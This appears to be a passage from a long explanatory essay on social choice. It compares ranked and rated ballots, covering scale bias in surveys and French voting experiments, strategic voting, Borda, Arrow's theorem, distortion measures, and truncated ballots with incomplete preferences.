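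Among the 973 parents in the analysis, the two methods put the qualities in almost the same order. The rank correlation between the averages was 0.966, where 1 would mean identical orders. "Acting like a child should" came last under both methods and honesty came first, so either method would have identified the group's favourite. Habits in using a scale do little harm to an average over many people if they are unrelated to those people's preferences.

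The methods differed much more in what they implied about individuals. In the rankings, parents who valued obedience and good manners tended to put less weight on curiosity and sound judgement. In the ratings, all 13 qualities were positively correlated, and the correlation between the two underlying values, conformity and self-direction, was 0.678. According to the paper, some parents rate everything highly and others don't, which makes any two qualities appear to go together. Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in the contrast between the two values in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings.

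That favours rankings, but less than it seems to. A parent who moves one quality up a ranking has to move another down, so the format itself creates opposition between qualities. Some parents may value both obedience and independence, and only the ratings would let them say so. The higher percentage counts in favour of rankings if the two values really are opposites, as the theory behind the study assumed. Researchers have not settled the matter. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) favoured ratings in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, whose subtitle refers to evidence for "the superior validity of ratings".

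Habits in using a scale distort comparisons more when they differ between the groups being compared. Harzing and colleagues surveyed students in 16 countries about the importance of things like job security and high earnings. The 1,965 undergraduates answered on a five-point scale and the 1,714 MBA students on a seven-point scale. The exact middle drew 21.2% of answers on the five-point scale and 13.2% on the seven-point scale, while the two ends together drew 28.2% and 23.2%. Some of that drop is automatic, since random answers would land on the middle of five options more often than the middle of seven. Countries also differed less in their use of the middle and the ends on the longer scale, but they still differed greatly in how readily people agreed.

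The MBA students also ranked their top three responses to several workplace problems. In one, a manager's boss gives clients wrong information about a product during a meeting, and the options include correcting the boss politely and saying nothing until afterwards. The researchers grouped 20 countries by how similar their answers were. When they used the rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland, and the four English-speaking Western countries formed a tight group, much as in earlier cultural research. When they used the ratings, the United States was closest to Malaysia. The researchers suspect that the ratings grouped countries by how people fill in scales.

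This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings and rankings covered different topics. People in neighbouring countries may handle an embarrassing boss in similar ways but want different things from a job.

### Grading presidential candidates

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at French polling stations during the first round of the 2012 presidential election. The researchers invited 4,319 voters to fill in two unofficial ballots, and 2,340 agreed. Participants marked which of the ten candidates they approved of on one ballot and graded each candidate on the other. The grading scale was 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1 to 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

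Participants rarely contradicted themselves. The researchers counted a voter's two ballots as inconsistent if the voter approved of one candidate and not another but graded the second higher. This happened in 3.8% of cases on the 0 to 2 scale, 3.4% on the −1 to 1 scale and 8.9% on the 0 to 20 scale. The test is not very demanding, since an approval ballot only divides the candidates into two groups, but the results suggest that voters' underlying ranking of the candidates was fairly stable.

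The grades themselves were less consistent across scales. The scales 0 to 2 and −1 to 1 both have three steps, so in theory a voter should subtract 1 from each grade when moving from the first to the second. After the researchers added 1 back to the grades on the second scale and weighted the samples to match the national vote, the average grade was 0.56 on the first scale and 0.82 on the second. Much of that gap may come from counting blanks as 0, which is the lowest grade on the first scale and the middle grade on the second.

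Blanks explain only part of the difference between the scales. The Green candidate, Eva Joly, got the top grade from 8% of voters on the 0 to 2 scale and from 20% on the −1 to 1 scale, and a blank can't count as a top grade. On the −1 to 1 scale, 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved of. On the 0 to 2 scale, 53% gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved of. Many voters apparently felt that they should give a positive number to anyone they supported, and the −1 to 1 scale has only one positive number. François Hollande won on every scale, but Marine Le Pen fell from fifth place on the 0 to 2 scale to eighth on the −1 to 1 scale, behind three minor candidates.

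*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports a second experiment, run during the 2017 election, which fixed the problem with blanks by counting each one as the lowest grade. It also assigned different scales at random within the same polling stations. Among 1,016 voters in Strasbourg, the little-known candidate Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2 and 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, after adding 1 to make the scales match. Le Pen went from 0.15 to 0.18, a difference that could easily be chance. The change in labels therefore moved Cheminade from just behind her to well ahead. Voters seem to have been reluctant to give a negative number to someone they knew nothing about, but not to Le Pen.

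At Hérouville, the other site, 661 voters graded candidates on a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. The main candidates did about equally well on both, after adjusting for the scales' different lengths. But 84% of voters used the full range of the shorter scale, compared with only 65% for the longer one. Nearly all voters gave somebody a 0, so those who didn't use the full range were mostly people who gave nobody the top grade. On a scale of 0 to 5, a voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 has only 60% as much influence on the contest between their favourite and least favourite candidates as a voter whose grades run from 0 to 5.

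Baujard and colleagues regard this as a flaw because it gives equal citizens unequal votes. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for score voting, thinks voters who avoid the ends of the scale are abstaining a little and leaving the decision to people who care more. That is a reasonable defence if those voters know they are doing it. But Spinelli also worries that some confuse voting with marking schoolwork, and the 2012 grades offer some support for this concern. On the 0 to 20 scale, which French schools use, about two-thirds of all grades were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20.

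Rescaling would restore equal influence by raising each voter's favourite to the top grade, but it would also override the low grades of voters who think all the candidates are bad. Baujard and colleagues describe a variant in which voters compare the real candidates with two imaginary ones, one absolutely good and one absolutely bad. Such voters could then keep their low grades, but the method assumes that the good candidate each voter imagines is equally good, and the bad one equally bad.

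### Exaggerating on purpose

So far the voters have reported their opinions honestly, if in different ways. They can also exaggerate to get the result they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five voters who grade three candidates from 0 to 4:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
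| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |

A has the highest mean and wins under score voting. Voter 3 likes C best, and can make C win by raising C from 3 to 4 and lowering A from 2 to 1. The means become 2.6 for C and 2.4 for A. The new ballot still ranks the candidates in Voter 3's true order of preference, so it contains no outright lie that anyone could detect.

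Ranked ballots prevent this trick but allow others. If the five voters rank the candidates in the order of their grades, A and C tie under the Borda count with 6 points each. Voter 3 can break the tie by ranking A last, below B, which gives C 6 points and A 5. This time the voter has to misstate a preference. Under plurality or instant runoff, C would win without any tricks, because three of the five voters rank C first.

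In theory, people who vote strategically on a score ballot should use only the highest and lowest grades, because intermediate grades reduce their influence. At Hérouville, only 11.7% of ballots with a 0 to 3 scale and 4.5% of those with a 0 to 5 scale had no intermediate grades. But these ballots did not decide an election, and Baujard and colleagues expect that parties and the media would teach voters to be more strategic if a score ballot ever counted.

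If strategic voters will give only the highest and lowest scores, a group could offer only those two. This is approval voting, in which people mark as many alternatives as they like and the one with the most marks wins. An approval ballot is a score ballot with only the grades 0 and 1. Voters can't exaggerate the gaps between alternatives, and everyone who approves of some alternatives but not all uses the full scale.

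However, voters still have to decide how good an alternative must be to earn their approval. The first two judges at the start of this section gave X a 6 and Y a 5. If they approve of anything above 5, they mark only X, which beats Y by 2 to 1. If they approve of anything from 5 up, they mark both, and Y wins by 3 to 2. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so a difference in leniency decides the winner, even though everyone judged both alternatives. Adding scores would have cancelled that difference, but the approval ballot converts the scores to 0 or 1 first. Approval voting measures support well only if people mean roughly the same thing by approving.

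Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a different remedy, called majority judgment. Voters grade each candidate, usually in words such as "excellent", "good" or "mediocre", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when the grades are sorted, so it doesn't matter how far above or below it the others are. In the example with three judges, X wins with a median of 6 to Y's 5. X still wins after the first two judges stretch their scores, with a median of 10 to Y's 0.

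Voter 3's exaggeration also fails under the median. Raising C and lowering A leaves both medians at 2, and B still wins with 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Balinski and Laraki argue more generally that a voter who thinks a candidate deserves more than the median can't raise it by exaggerating their grade upward, and giving a lower grade can only move the median further from what they think is right. The reverse holds for a voter who thinks the candidate deserves less. Honest grading is therefore the best policy for voters who want each candidate to get the grade they think is right.

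Most voters probably care more about who wins. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover pointed out that Voter 3, who thinks B deserves a 0, can stop B from winning by raising A's score from 2 to 4. A's median then rises to 4, and A wins. Voter 3 prefers this result to a win for B, although A is not their favourite.

Another weakness of medians is that leniency no longer cancels out, even if everybody grades everything. Suppose three judges give X the grades 2, 5 and 8, and give Y the grades 4, 4 and 9. X wins with a median of 5 to Y's 4. If the first judge adds 3 to both grades, X has 5, 5 and 8, while Y has 7, 4 and 9. Y now wins with a median of 7 to X's 5, although the first judge still grades Y 2 points above X.

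Majority judgment therefore requires voters to share a standard for each grade, although the steps between grades need not be equal. Using words as grades may help, because "good", unlike 7, has a meaning outside the ballot. But people don't always agree on what the words mean. Harzing and colleagues cite a 1996 study that measured how strong such labels sound in different languages. English speakers put "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87. The Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good".

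## What rankings leave out

Rankings avoid scoring bias by recording only the order of the alternatives. They omit how far apart the alternatives are, which sometimes matters more than the order.

### A narrow majority that hardly cares

Suppose 101 people vote between X and Y. Of these, 51 slightly prefer X but value each alternative at about 0.5, while the other 50 value Y at 1 and X at 0. X wins with a total value of about 25.5, whereas Y would have been worth about 75.5, so the group gets roughly a third of the welfare it could have had. The ballots would have been the same if the 51 had cared intensely and the 50 hardly at all.

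Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible value of

(total welfare of the best alternative) / (total welfare of the winner),

taken over every set of ballots and all the utilities that could lie behind them. According to Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, researchers usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do in this example.

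With two alternatives, the possible loss depends on the size of the majority. If a share s of the voters prefer X, each of them values X at 1/2 or more, so X is worth at least s/2 per voter and Y at most 1 − s/2. The winner therefore provides at least s/(2 − s) of the best available welfare, which is a third for a bare majority, half for a two-thirds majority and 82% for a nine-in-ten majority.

The loss can be much greater with more alternatives. When plurality chooses among m alternatives, the winner has at least 1/m of the first choices, and a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to that voter, so the winner is worth at least 1/m² per voter. At that minimum, the winner's supporters value every alternative at 1/m. A rival can have at most 1/m of the first choices, and voters who rank neither first value the rival at 1/2 at most, so it can be worth up to 1/2 + 1/m² per voter. The ratio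 of the rival's value to the winner's gives a distortion of 1 + m²/2, which is 3 with two alternatives and 13.5 with five. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) confirms that distortion grows at least in proportion to m² under any deterministic rule that uses only rankings. Rules that pick the winner partly by lottery can reduce the growth to roughly the square root of m.

The distortion of the Borda count has no limit at all. Three voters are enough to show why:

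| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | X | X | X |
| 3rd | B | C | A |
| 4th | C | A | B |

X wins the Borda count with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, and is also the Condorcet winner. If each voter cares only about their first choice, X is worth nothing to anybody. But if each voter values their top two equally, at 0.5 each, X is worth 1.5 in total and every other alternative 0.5. Both cases are consistent with the same ballots, so we can't tell from the rankings alone whether X is the best compromise or worthless to everyone.

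Rules that use only rankings can guarantee better results if voters' preferences reflect distance, such as the distance between their political positions and the candidates'. A voter who is close to one candidate can't then be far from another with a similar position. Researchers compare the total distance between the voters and the winner with the lowest total any candidate would give. Anshelevich and colleagues report that a rule discovered in 2020 never exceeds three times that minimum, however many candidates there are, and that no rule without a lottery can guarantee better.

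Ordinalists, who think group decisions should rest on order alone, can reply that distortion assumes what is in dispute. If the 51 voters in the first example have utilities of 0.51 for X and 0.49 for Y, multiplying both numbers by 100 gives X the higher total, yet none of those voters would choose or rank anything differently. Only the assumption that everyone's utilities add up to 1 rules out this rescaling. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) acknowledges that without some such restriction, rankings provide little information about total welfare. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, as *Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out, and a rule with a terrible worst case may do well on most ballots.

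The economist Eric Maskin (2024) offers a more practical defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He notes that we can check someone's ranking by offering them a choice, but have no similar test for the strength of their preferences. Economists can offer people lotteries between alternatives, but the answers also depend on how people feel about risk. Given these replies, it is hard to say exactly how much welfare a group loses by using rankings. But the 50 voters in the example may still care more than the 51, and in a small group everyone may know it.

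### Borda's equal steps

The Borda count is an attempt to recover some of this information from the rankings by treating every step in rank as equally important. Borda argued that we have no reason to place a voter's middle choice nearer to the top than to the bottom. This is reasonable as an average if the alternatives' values are spread evenly. If the values of three alternatives are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0.25. But if we know that excellent alternatives are rarer than mediocre ones, we have reason to expect a larger top step, even if we know nothing about the individual voter. If values follow an exponential distribution, for example, the gap between first and second is on average twice the gap between second and third.

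Most people who make decisions for others don't treat the steps between ranks as equal either. In Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment, participants assigned tasks to strangers, and more than 60% followed rules that give more weight to moving somebody up from last place than to moving somebody up to first. Participants may simply have wanted to spare people their worst option, so this doesn't refute Borda. But they did seem to infer from the rankings how strongly people felt. When the researchers made an option that participants had not chosen unavailable but left it in the rankings, decisions changed little. When they removed it from the rankings too, participants often switched.

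Borda's method has a more serious problem when someone adds a near-copy of an existing alternative. In the table below, which uses an example from Maskin, 45 of 100 voters prefer X to Y and 55 prefer Y to X.

| | 45 voters | 55 voters | Borda points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Z | X, Y | Y, X | X 45, Y 55 | Y |
| Z just below X | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z | X 145, Y 110, Z 45 | X |
| Z last | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | X 145, Y 155, Z 0 | Y |

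If Z is a slightly worse version of X, such as the same holiday in a shabbier hotel, everyone ranks Z directly below X, as in the second row. X then wins by 35 points, although 55 of the 100 voters still prefer Y to X. Adding Z moves Y from second to third place on 45 ballots but doesn't lower X on any.

A near-copy of a candidate tends to hurt the original under plurality by splitting its vote, but it can help under the Borda count, so each side has a reason to nominate inferior versions of its favourite. If Y's supporters add W, a slightly worse version of Y, the ballots become X, Z, Y, W and Y, W, X, Z, and Y wins by 210 to 190. The copy has to be recognisably worse. Before W was added, if half the voters in each group had put Z above X, X and Z would each have scored 95 and Y would have won with 110.

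An ordinalist can answer that these objections apply to Borda's points rather than to rankings. Instant runoff and pairwise majorities assign no distances between ranks, and both elect Y in all three rows. Condorcet took this view, complaining that Borda's method used comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's complaint reappears as one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Arrow wanted a rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

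- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ordering of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

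If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five. The Borda count satisfies the first four but not independence. Between the last two rows of the table, the group's order of X and Y changes even though no individual's does. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can produce a cycle.

The usual proof starts with the other four conditions and derives a dictator. Call a group decisive if society prefers one alternative to another whenever everyone in the group does. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two members, split it in two, and suppose that people's rankings are:

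| Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers A to C, Group 1 has prevailed against everyone else, because only Group 1 has that preference. If society does not prefer A to C, it finds C at least as good as A. Since it prefers B to C, it also prefers B to A. Only Group 2 has that preference, so Group 2 has prevailed. By independence, the successful group would prevail on that pair however anyone ranked the third alternative.

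A group that can prevail on one pair can prevail on all of them. Suppose Group 1 prevailed on A over C. Let its members rank A, C, B, and let everyone else put C above both A and B. Society prefers A to C because Group 1 prevails, and C to B because everybody does, so it prefers A to B. But the others could have ordered A and B in any way, so by independence society prefers A to B whenever everyone in Group 1 does. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so Group 1 is decisive and we can split it again. Eventually the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

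The argument depends on the input containing only rankings. When only Group 1 prefers A to C, the rankings of those two alternatives are the same whether its members prefer A strongly or barely, so the rule must give the same answer in both cases. A rule that adds scores can choose A in the first case and C in the second, so winning once doesn't make Group 1 decisive, and the proof fails.

Score voting satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to scores. Whether X beats Y depends only on the scores people give to X and Y. But in practice it escapes Arrow's problem only if people keep those scores the same when the other alternatives change. Six of the eleven travellers prefer Fiji to the South Pole. If all eleven give their favourite 10 and the other 0, Fiji wins by 60 to 50. Then a caving trip is added. The six dread caving so much that they raise the South Pole to 7 and give caving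 0. The other five give the South Pole 10, caving 5 and Fiji 0. The South Pole now wins with 92 points to Fiji's 60, although nobody has changed their mind about either place.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, explain that Arrow also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that removing alternatives from the menu should not alter how society orders the rest. Adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on the current menu violates this assumption, although the result still doesn't depend on anything outside the menu. If utilities are instead scaled over everything that could conceivably be on offer, the order of the remaining alternatives stays the same as the menu changes, but it depends on what people think of things they can't have.

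Word grades have a similar limit. Morreau shows in *Grading in Groups* that an impossibility like Arrow's can return when people have different thresholds for awarding a grade. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover voters who call alternatives good or bad instead of ranking them.

Ordinalists can fairly say that scores avoid Arrow's theorem only if people share a fixed scale, which ordinalists doubt. Adding the caving trip does not change how anyone ranks Fiji against the South Pole, and a majority still prefers Fiji. The theorem shows that every ranking rule must break a condition on some set of ballots, but not how often. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, pairwise majorities satisfy every condition except unrestricted domain.

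### Should the third alternative matter?

Independence is the most disputed of Arrow's conditions. Its main attraction is that it prevents spoilers, but it can also exclude information that seems relevant. Peitler and Schlag borrow an extreme example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. The children's rankings of x and y don't show this difference in stakes. If we also knew that each of the four would rank their own death far below both x and y, we could see how little the extra toy means to them, but a voting rule that satisfies independence cannot use that comparison.

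Maskin proposes a weaker condition that lets society's ordering of X and Y also depend on how many alternatives each person places between them. In the second row of the Borda table, 45 voters put Z between X and Y, which suggests they see a large gap. In the third row they put Z last, so the gap may be small. Suppose a voter's three values are 10, 7 and 0, but we don't know which belongs to which alternative. The gap between X and Y is 10 if Z is in the middle, 7 if Z is first and 3 if Z is last. Whatever the three values are, the gap is largest with Z in the middle. This supports Maskin's inference as long as we have no advance reason to expect particular values for particular alternatives.

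The weaker condition still rules out the usual kind of spoiler. In Maskin's example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Rubio is not between Kasich and Trump on their ballots before or after the change, so Maskin's condition requires Kasich and Trump to finish in the same order both times. Plurality violates this condition. The Borda count elects Kasich in both cases.

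Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several mild ones, such as treating voters equally and alternatives equally. Another of the mild conditions, consistency, requires that if separate parts of the electorate all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative also wins when they vote together. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three candidates that meet Maskin's weaker condition and the remaining standard ones. The case for Borda therefore needs the consistency requirement as well as the argument about intensity.

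The argument about intensity can fail when one alternative is a near-copy of another. If we know that Z is a slightly worse version of X, a voter who ranks Z between X and Y tells us almost nothing about how much they prefer X to Y. Maskin answers that a group often adopts a rule before it knows what the alternatives will be, and so can't treat any of them as special. But people can nominate alternatives after they learn the rule. His proposal also can't help the 101 voters at the start of this section, because they have only two alternatives and so can't rank anything between them.

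### Burying a rival

All of this assumes that people rank the alternatives honestly. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. This is true of any rule that accepts every possible ranking, picks a single winner and allows at least three alternatives to win, unless the winner is always one particular voter's favourite.

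A simple way for a voter to help a favorite win is to rank a strong rival last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four candidates. Voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D, and the other two rank B, A, C, D. B wins the Borda count by 8 points to A's 7. If Voter 1 submits A, C, D, B instead, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7.

The other two voters can retaliate by submitting B, C, D, A. If all three voters rank their favorite's main rival last, B and C tie with 6 points each, while A and D have 3 each. C could then win, although every voter prefers both A and B to C. Borda is said to have replied to such criticism that his method was meant for honest people. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa had wanted voters to take oaths before voting.

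The theorem counts against rankings only if another type of ballot does better, and Gibbard proved a more general version that also covers scores. If at least three alternatives can win, no voter is a dictator, and the rule doesn't use chance, then no type of ballot gives every voter a way to vote that is always best. Rankings have a clear advantage when there are only two alternatives. Under majority rule, a voter who prefers X can do no better than ranking X first, but on a score ballot the same voter can help X more by scoring X 10 and the other alternative 0 instead of an honest 6 and 5. Neither theorem shows how often manipulation succeeds. Voter 1 needed a close contest, a good idea of how the others would vote, and opponents who didn't respond.

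### Useful information in unreliable scores

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that throwing away the scores can waste information, even if nobody exaggerates and the group knows nothing about how people use the scale. In the simplest case, there are two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer reads a different paper. Each reviewer gives better papers higher scores, but may otherwise use the scale in any way. Rankings are useless here because nobody has read both papers. Anyone relying on them has to guess at random and will be right half the time.

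Choosing the paper with the higher score is not reliably better than choosing at random. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two papers. The lenient reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the worse one 8, while the strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2. The lenient reviewer's paper will get the higher score either way, so if we assign the papers at random, this method picks the better one half the time.

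However, the gap between the scores contains a clue. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 9 and 2, a gap of 7. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse one, they are 8 and 4, a gap of 4. Wang and Shah's method chooses the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap).

That gives a probability of 0.9375 for the gap of 7 and 0.9 for the gap of 4, so the method is right 93.75% of the time under the first assignment and 10% of the time under the second. The average is about 51.9%.

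This works for any two reviewers because each would score the better paper higher. The score differences in favour of the better paper under the two possible assignments therefore always add up to a positive number. If one assignment makes the worse paper look better, the other must make the better paper look better by a larger margin. A method that gives large gaps more weight than small ones will then be right more than half the time.

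The method needs random assignment, and it must also choose partly at random, because Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule does better than a coin toss in every case. Comparing mean or median scores doesn't either, even with more reviewers. They extend the method to longer lists of papers, where each reviewer scores two. If every true order is equally likely at the start, the extended method recovers the whole order more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings.

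The improvement can be small. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the method was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a reduction of about 9%. With two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it reduced errors by about 25%, but picking the higher score would have eliminated them. The advantage shrank as the list of papers grew. Wang and Shah exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and rankings are often easier to collect.

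An ordinalist could point out that the organisers created the problem by giving each reviewer only one paper, since in this model a single reviewer who read both could always rank them correctly. Authors might also object to a process that sometimes deliberately picks the paper with the lower score. Still, conferences can't ask every reviewer to read every paper, and the result disproves the common belief that uncalibrated scores contain no information beyond their order.

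### When each input is safer

Rankings are safer than ratings when everybody can compare all the alternatives, people use rating scales in different or unknown ways, and the stakes are high enough to tempt them to exaggerate. Public elections usually meet these conditions. Even there, a bare majority is weak evidence about total welfare, and a wide majority is much better evidence. If outsiders can add alternatives to the list, the group should avoid the Borda count or limit nominations.

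Scores are safer when different people have to judge different alternatives, as long as the organisers assign the alternatives at random. Scores also suit small groups in which some members have far more at stake and the others trust them to say so, as with the judge who is allergic to shellfish. The scale should have fixed reference points that everyone understands in the same way, so that adding an alternative doesn't change the scores of the others. The people scoring should also have little to gain from exaggerating.

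A group can also collect rankings and ask a few questions about how strongly members hold their preferences. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) proves that a limited number of such questions can reduce distortion well below what any method can achieve with rankings alone. The 101 voters could have ranked X and Y, seen how close the result was, and only then discussed how much they cared. They could still exaggerate, and their answers would be hard to compare, so this works best when members have reason to be honest with one another.

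## Deciding whether to require a full ranking

A truncated ballot is a ranked ballot that leaves some alternatives unranked, as when a voter ranks only three of nine. The vote's designer can accept such ballots, reject them, or print only three lines so that no one can rank more. The best choice depends largely on why voters leave alternatives unranked.

### What a blank can mean

Suppose the vacation club adds six destinations to its list, including Lisbon and Oslo, and Ann ranks only Anaheim, Hawaii and Orlando. She may have left out Lisbon and Oslo because she thinks they are equally good, knows nothing about them, refuses to help either one win, or got tired of ranking. She may also know both cities well and still be unable to compare them.

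Completeness implies that Ann considers the two cities equally good, whatever her reason for ranking neither above the other. *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots* (Duricy, 2023) models truncated ballots this way, with all unranked candidates tied for last. This is accurate if Ann dislikes both cities equally, but if she has never heard of Oslo, it treats her ignorance as a low opinion.

Counting rules treat blanks in various ways, but none can recover the reason for them. The design of the ballot can help, and each reason calls for something different:

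| Why Ann left the blank | What would help |
|---|---|
| The cities are equally good | A ballot that allows ties |
| She knows too little about them | More information, or a "don't know" option |
| She won't support either | A way to mark alternatives as unacceptable |
| She got tired | A shorter list, or ranking in stages |
| She can't compare them | A "can't compare" option, or permission to leave blanks |

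Requiring a full ranking without ties is even stricter than requiring completeness. A voter who is indifferent between two candidates has complete preferences in Arrow's sense, but still has to invent an order for them.

### Two careers and a small raise

A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer or a musician and can't say which would be better. Then the orchestra raises its offer slightly. If the graduate had been indifferent between the two careers, they would now prefer music. But they may prefer the new music job to the old one and still be as torn between music and law as before, which suggests that they find the careers incomparable. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both discussed such cases.

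A graduate who was indifferent between the law job (L) and the original music job (M) could not react like this. Indifference means that M is at least as good as L. Since the better-paid music job (M+) is at least as good as M, transitivity makes M+ at least as good as L. If L were also at least as good as M+, then by transitivity again M would be at least as good as M+, which contradicts the preference for the raise. An indifferent graduate must therefore prefer M+ to L.

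The argument rules out indifference, but the graduate may still not know which career is better. Someone who thinks either career could turn out anywhere from dreadful to wonderful has no reason to choose based on a small raise. A year in each job might resolve that uncertainty, whereas Raz thought that some options remain incomparable however much we know about them. Chang agrees that none of the three usual verdicts (better, worse or equally good) fits such cases, but thinks the careers can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth verdict that a ranked ballot also can't record.

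The mathematician Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, quote him asking, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" Aumann worked out a theory of choice under risk without the assumption. Instead of one utility function, a person can have several, and prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. Applied to the graduate, who may be unsure how to weigh security against creativity, the idea looks like this:

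| | Value if security matters most | Value if creativity matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 |
| Music | 5 | 8 |
| Music with a raise | 6 | 9 |

The raise improves the music job in both columns, so the graduate prefers it to the original job. Law is better than both music jobs in the first column and worse in the second, so the graduate has no preference between law and either music job. These preferences are transitive but not complete.

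### Does choosing fill the gaps?

Economists often reply that the graduate will end up doing something. If we define preference by what people choose, every choice fills a gap in the ranking, and completeness follows almost automatically. *Transitivity and Completeness* adds that behaviour may never distinguish incomparability from indifference. If someone picks law on some days and music on others, an observer can always conclude that the two are equally good.

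*Transitivity and Completeness* also describes how people with incomplete preferences can lose money. The graduate holds the law job, swaps it for the music job, pays a little for the raise, and then swaps back to law. The graduate now has the same job as at the start but less money. This works only if people are willing to swap things they can't compare, and a graduate who sees the loss coming can refuse the last swap.

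Defining preference by choice can be misleading, because people without a settled preference may favour different options depending on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment with two options that differed on two criteria, one of them pollution. When 104 subjects chose between the options, 48% took the one that did better on pollution. Another 170 did a matching task, in which people set a value that would make two options equally good, and only 12% of them favoured the option that did better on pollution. A single complete ranking can't account for both results unless the two groups had very different tastes.

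Observers may be able to detect incomparability from people's choices. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices under uncertainty are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences. Some of their subjects made incompatible choices, which the researchers interpret as an inability to rank the options.

### Letting people say that they don't know

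Nielsen and Rigotti asked people more directly. They had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers ignored the "don't know" answers and used the rest to predict what each subject would choose in a further question, then paid some subjects based on that prediction. This gave people a reason to answer "I don't know" when they were unsure.

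Thirty-nine percent of the subjects answered "don't know" at least once, but they gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seemed to understand how it differed from a tie. When the researchers offered the same gamble twice, 93% called it a tie and less than 1% said they didn't know. Subjects also tended to report ties when gambles were similar and to answer "don't know" when they were very different, as we would expect from the career example.

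Uncertainty about the dictionary was not the main cause. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. For another group, the researchers hid some payments and wrote others as long sums, and the figure was 76%. In one pair shown to that group, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb and different, unknown amounts if it was. Faced with that pair, 36% of subjects said they didn't know and 51% called the gambles equal. Both answers are sensible, so even a form that offers "don't know" and "equal" as separate options won't fully distinguish ignorance from indifference.

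The 639 subjects also made the same comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" options. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when those options were available. Forced choices were intransitive in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the unforced comparisons, or 3.3% with ties included.

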